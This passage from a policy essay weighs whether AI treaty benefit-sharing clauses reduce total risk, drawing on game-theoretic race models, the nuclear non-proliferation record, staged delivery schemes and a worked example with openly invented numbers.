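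How much a month of delay helps also depends on the danger. Software companies can issue a fix in days or weeks, so a six-month lead gives them several chances to act. Governments need much longer to build vaccine factories or improve hospital ventilation. Pilz and colleagues also warn that in biotechnology the attacker may keep the advantage even if the defender has a better model. Delaying a model that helps with pathogens by six months would still postpone the danger, but most countries would be hardly better prepared afterward.

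A clause could allow for these differences by tying delivery to events instead of dates. The supplier might hand over a model once open-weight models had matched it on tests of each dangerous ability, which would add almost no exposure for any recipient with its own chips. At present the wait would be perhaps half a year, short enough for many governments to accept. Under a treaty that had stopped open-weight releases, open-weight models might never catch up, and recipients would then get nothing stronger than what was already public on the day they signed.

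## Whether sharing buys more restraint than it costs

A clause that spreads some capability can still lower the total risk if it persuades states to join the treaty or to stop racing. Suppliers would in effect be trading technology for restraint, and the value of that trade is hard to judge because nobody can observe what a state would have done without the offer.

### A bargain between a leader and a laggard

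Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models this kind of trade mathematically. Two states compete in a technology such as AI, and the leader knows more than the laggard. Whoever is ahead gets most of the rewards, but new technologies can go wrong, and some of the damage falls on both states.

The two can sometimes avoid a race with a bargain that has three parts:

1. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, the kind that would bring dominance.
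2. The leader shares other discoveries with it in return.
3. If either side breaks its promise, the other stops co-operating and the race resumes.

The laggard gets useful technology without paying for the research. The leader has one fewer competitor, and both face less danger because fewer people are trying out untested systems. Each side keeps its word to avoid a race, so no court has to enforce the deal.

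Paying the laggard to stay out of the race, instead of sharing benefits with it, can fail, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the leader starts three discoveries ahead and makes one more each year, and the laggard has no hope of catching up from six behind. If the laggard takes cash and stops its research, it will be six behind after three years. It can then no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and would do better to start racing in the second year, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it has little reason to pay in the first year. One large payment at the start doesn't help, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway.

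If the leader instead shares one older discovery for each new one it makes, the gap stays at three discoveries. The laggard could resume the race in year ten from as good a position as it had on the first day, so the leader still has a reason to keep sharing.

Money and hosted services are safer to share because the recipient learns little from them. But for the same reason, the recipient falls further behind and loses the threat it uses to hold the supplier to the deal. To preserve that threat, the supplier has to pass on some real capability.

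A treaty that also stopped the leader from training more powerful models would ease this problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues would stop everyone from doing so, which would keep the gap roughly the same whatever the supplier provided. Cash or hosted access might then be enough, but the recipient's threat would still weaken as its engineers moved on to other work.

### How far behind the laggard has to be

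Stafford and Trager find that when dominance is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard close behind has a good chance of winning and will not give that up for some of the leader's other discoveries. If the laggard is very far behind, the leader has little to fear and would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

Most countries that would receive benefits under an AI treaty are very far behind. A country without a large data centre is not racing to build frontier models, so it needs no incentive to stop. Suppliers want other things from it, such as letting inspectors in, refusing to host banned training and not reselling chips. The model does not include the value of those promises.

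The bargain better suits countries with money and engineers, such as South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. China, the rival that American officials worry about most, may be too close to the frontier for the bargain to work, since its best open-weight models are only months behind.

Stafford and Trager show with their model that these bargains do not require perfect monitoring by either side, which is encouraging because the methods for monitoring chips are still unfinished. A secret programme is expensive and may fail, while a laggard gets the shared discoveries for free, so it may decide not to cheat.

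The model assumes that the leader can share one kind of technology and withhold another. That assumption is doubtful for AI if the shared technology is a general-purpose AI model, and more doubtful if it is an agent that can do AI research.

### When help draws a laggard into the race

Stafford, Trager and Allan Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states use a new technology before they have learned to make it safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is weak, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Helping it catch up could therefore add a second state willing to take the risk.

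The result reverses when the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. Such a laggard will cut corners because gambling is its best chance of winning. If it draws level, it has less need to gamble, and the danger to both falls. Sharing could then make everyone safer, but few governments would agree to help a bitter enemy that had nearly caught up with them. A benefit-sharing clause would mostly help weaker and less hostile states, and in the model, sharing with such states increases the danger.

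Sharing safety methods may also lead states to start using the riskiest technologies, which they had been avoiding, because those technologies now seem safer. That would cancel some or all of the gain in safety. Safety research is therefore less clearly harmless to share, though it's still hard to see why the parties to a treaty would want each other to run their systems less safely.

Inspections and joint laboratories would also show states how far ahead their rivals were. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, but may compete harder and neglect safety when they learn they are close.

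A recipient could also spend its gains on weapons. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study transfers of dual-use technology from a rich country to a poorer one when both can arm. In that setting, even a technology that only raised farm output could worry the recipient's neighbours, because it would free money for the army.

### Forty capable states and nine arsenals

Models like these can show how a bargain might work, but not how often it does. The best evidence on that is the nuclear record. In 2004 a United Nations panel counted at least 40 states with the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons at fairly short notice, but only nine countries have them. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s, as Robichaud recounts in Asterisk.

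Only nine of the 40 governments able to build a bomb have done so. That difference doesn't measure the NPT's effect, because some of the 40 would never have wanted a bomb. Others owed part of their ability to peaceful-uses assistance, so one drawback of the bargain is that it helped raise the number to 40.

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to it and its safeguards. But Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all had active weapons programmes and at first declined to join. A treaty will have a good record if the governments that most want weapons stay out, whether or not it changes any government's mind.

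Statisticians have struggled with this problem. A companion article, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, lists 13 studies. Six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Matthew Fuhrmann, whose earlier work linked civilian assistance to weapons programmes, compiled that list with Yonatan Lupu. In 2016 the two published a more careful study of their own. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in a given year. They then compared members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. By their estimate, a non-member had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and a member had a 1.14% chance. (Both figures are well above Miller's rates for starting a programme, probably because they also count programmes already under way.)

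If the comparison is fair, membership cut the risk by more than four-fifths. But the researchers could match countries only on what outsiders can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has every reason to hide that intention. CSIS reports that unobserved differences between the countries would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The study is therefore good evidence that the treaty reduced the risk, but weaker evidence of how much.

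### Guarantees, sanctions and reactors

It is hard to credit any one measure for nuclear restraint because several changes happened together. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Exporters tightened their controls in the same period, and the number of parties to the NPT rose from 46 to 91 by 1975.

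Security guarantees probably best explain why rich American allies such as West Germany and Japan, which had dangerous neighbours and could have built nuclear weapons, did not. They do not explain the restraint of Egypt or Sweden, which had no such guarantee. Sanctions and the threat of force seem to have mattered most for governments that depended on foreign trade or aid, and less for the most determined ones, such as North Korea and Pakistan. Asterisk suggests that a fourth factor, the growing sense that respectable states do not seek the bomb, may have mattered more than any of these. But the effect of a norm is even harder to measure than that of a guarantee, and the treaty itself helped to create this norm.

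Isolating the effect of the assistance clause is even harder. Every party to the NPT received the same promise in Article IV, so researchers can't compare members that received it with members that didn't.

Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, examined why several states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and found that offering nuclear technology was an effective way to persuade them. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined partly to get the technology from Western suppliers. The offer worked better after 1974, when most major suppliers began to require buyers to accept non-proliferation agreements.

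A country with no interest in weapons could join the NPT to get help with a power station and give up nothing it wanted. Gibbons replies that membership makes it harder for a government to change its mind later. This matters because governments change. Iran ratified the treaty under the Shah in 1970, and the revolutionary government inherited his government's obligations along with the reactor. Those obligations did not stop Iran's enrichment, but they gave inspectors a legal right to ask about it.

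Egypt shows the limits of this kind of influence. It later turned to Russia for its power reactors and has not accepted the IAEA's stricter inspections. A supplier can insist on conditions only while nobody else offers similar technology without them.

### Tying AI benefits to conduct

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI among a group of states led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also commit to using tools such as export controls on chips to stop non-members from undermining those efforts. The shared benefits would partly compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the group could expel a state that broke the rules and cut off its access to frontier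 hardware and software.

By O'Keefe's figures, the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, so expulsion is a serious threat, at least for now. But an expelled state would have an alternative, as Egypt did. It could already run free Chinese models on the chips it had, and O'Keefe also mentions China's efforts to build its own chip industry.

O'Keefe also recognises that a badly designed clause could let a state break the agreement and keep the chips and model weights it had received. Sharing therefore has to be useful to recipients and "robust to their defection", but few of the possible benefits meet both conditions.

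#### Who qualifies

A membership test encourages restraint only if a state can pass it by changing its behavior. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a plan by Trager and others that includes such a test. An international body would certify states that enforced common safety rules, and certified states would have to restrict their trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The reward for certification would be market access, so the plan would transfer little technology beyond ordinary trade. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

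American chip policy has instead sorted countries by how friendly they are to the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends keeping a system of country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states. This may be sensible diplomacy, but it gives friendly governments little reason to accept inspections, and it gives no reason to governments that can't become friends.

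Some countries might hold back from building frontier AI without promising to. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, suggests giving other countries access to useful AI applications so that they feel less need for their own frontier computing. Sharing applications is cheap and fairly safe, but it would have little effect on a government that wants its own systems for status or security.

A state that already has a serious AI programme would probably ask for more than services, perhaps a vote on how the leading models are used or military guarantees. If suppliers make generous offers only to such states, others may start programmes to be rewarded for stopping them, much as Saudi Arabia gained by holding out on enrichment. Making offers early helps, because a government gives up a plan more easily than a working laboratory.

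#### Delivering in stages

Suppliers can limit the damage from a bad choice of partner by sharing benefits in stages. A new member might get money and narrow applications on signing, hosted general models after a year of full access for inspectors, and monitored computing time after three years. Each stage would depend on good conduct in the previous one.

A delivery schedule stops discouraging violations once the supplier has delivered everything, because the recipient has no further benefits to lose by breaking the agreement. Benefits renewed each year, such as hosted access, avoid this problem because the supplier can always withhold the next year's benefits.

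Suppose a government values its hosted access at $100 million a year and expects ten more years of it. If it has an even chance of being caught running a banned project and losing that access, cheating would cost it $500 million on average, so only a project worth more than that would tempt it. If the supplier had instead delivered nine-tenths of the value at the start, as model weights and training for engineers, with the rest to come as updates and courses, the average loss would be only $50 million.

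Suspension therefore works for services but has very little effect on weights and training. Chips fall in between, since they keep working after a breach but eventually need replacing.

Suppliers must also be willing to use the penalty. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities, and a government might hesitate to switch off a service that foreign hospitals relied on. It would help if the supplier could stop the next stage and any access useful for AI research while leaving medical services running. This partial penalty hurts the recipient less, but the supplier is more likely to impose it. It also leaves some monitoring in place, whereas after a full cut-off the supplier could no longer see what the recipient was doing.

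### One clause under two sets of assumptions

Imagine a treaty that invites 50 states, of which 20 would join without any benefits. Over ten years, each state that stays out has on average a 6% chance of building a dangerous system, and each member has a 2% chance. All these numbers are invented. The expected number of dangerous programmes is then:

30 × 6% + 20 × 2% = 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2

Negotiators now add a clause that gives every member access to hosted models and some monitored computing time. In the optimistic case, 20 more states join. Before joining, they were as dangerous as other outsiders, but membership restrains them. Access to the models and computing time raises each member's risk by only a fifth.

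In the pessimistic case, only five more states join. They had little interest in dangerous AI, so their risk would have been the lower 2% even outside the treaty. The help doubles each member's risk.

| | No clause | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members, out of 50 | 20 | 40 | 25 |
| Ten-year risk for each member | 2% | 2.4% | 4% |
| Dangerous programmes expected outside the treaty | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
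| Dangerous programmes expected among members | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The same clause cuts the expected number of dangerous programmes by more than a quarter in one case and raises it by almost as much in the other. The number of dangerous programmes among members is about the same in both. The difference is how many risky states the clause brings in from outside, which nuclear researchers have found hard to establish.

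The clause also helps the 20 states that would have joined without it, so it must attract enough new members to offset the risk this adds. If the newcomers are typical outsiders and help multiplies a member's risk by 1.2, three new members are enough. To break even, the clause needs five if the multiplier is 1.4 and 20 if it is 2. At 3, help cancels the whole effect of membership, and no number of new members can make the clause worthwhile.

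That limit is the outsiders' risk divided by the members' risk. On Fuhrmann and Lupu's figures for the NPT, it would be almost six. Miller estimates that states with nuclear energy programmes had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, which is far below the limit. Taken at face value, the two results suggest that the nuclear bargain was a good one, at least where the assistance was power stations. But selection could have shaped both results, and the margin for enrichment technology would be much smaller.

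For AI, the multiplier depends largely on which benefit is shared. Narrow applications and finished products should barely raise it. Training and unmonitored chips could raise it a good deal for a country that lacked only those. Sharing model weights could also raise the risk outside the treaty, which the table leaves out, because a thief could pass them to states that never joined.

The table also covers only danger. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that billions of people could miss out on AI's benefits on current trends. A clause that left the total risk unchanged but gave those people better medicine would still be worth having.
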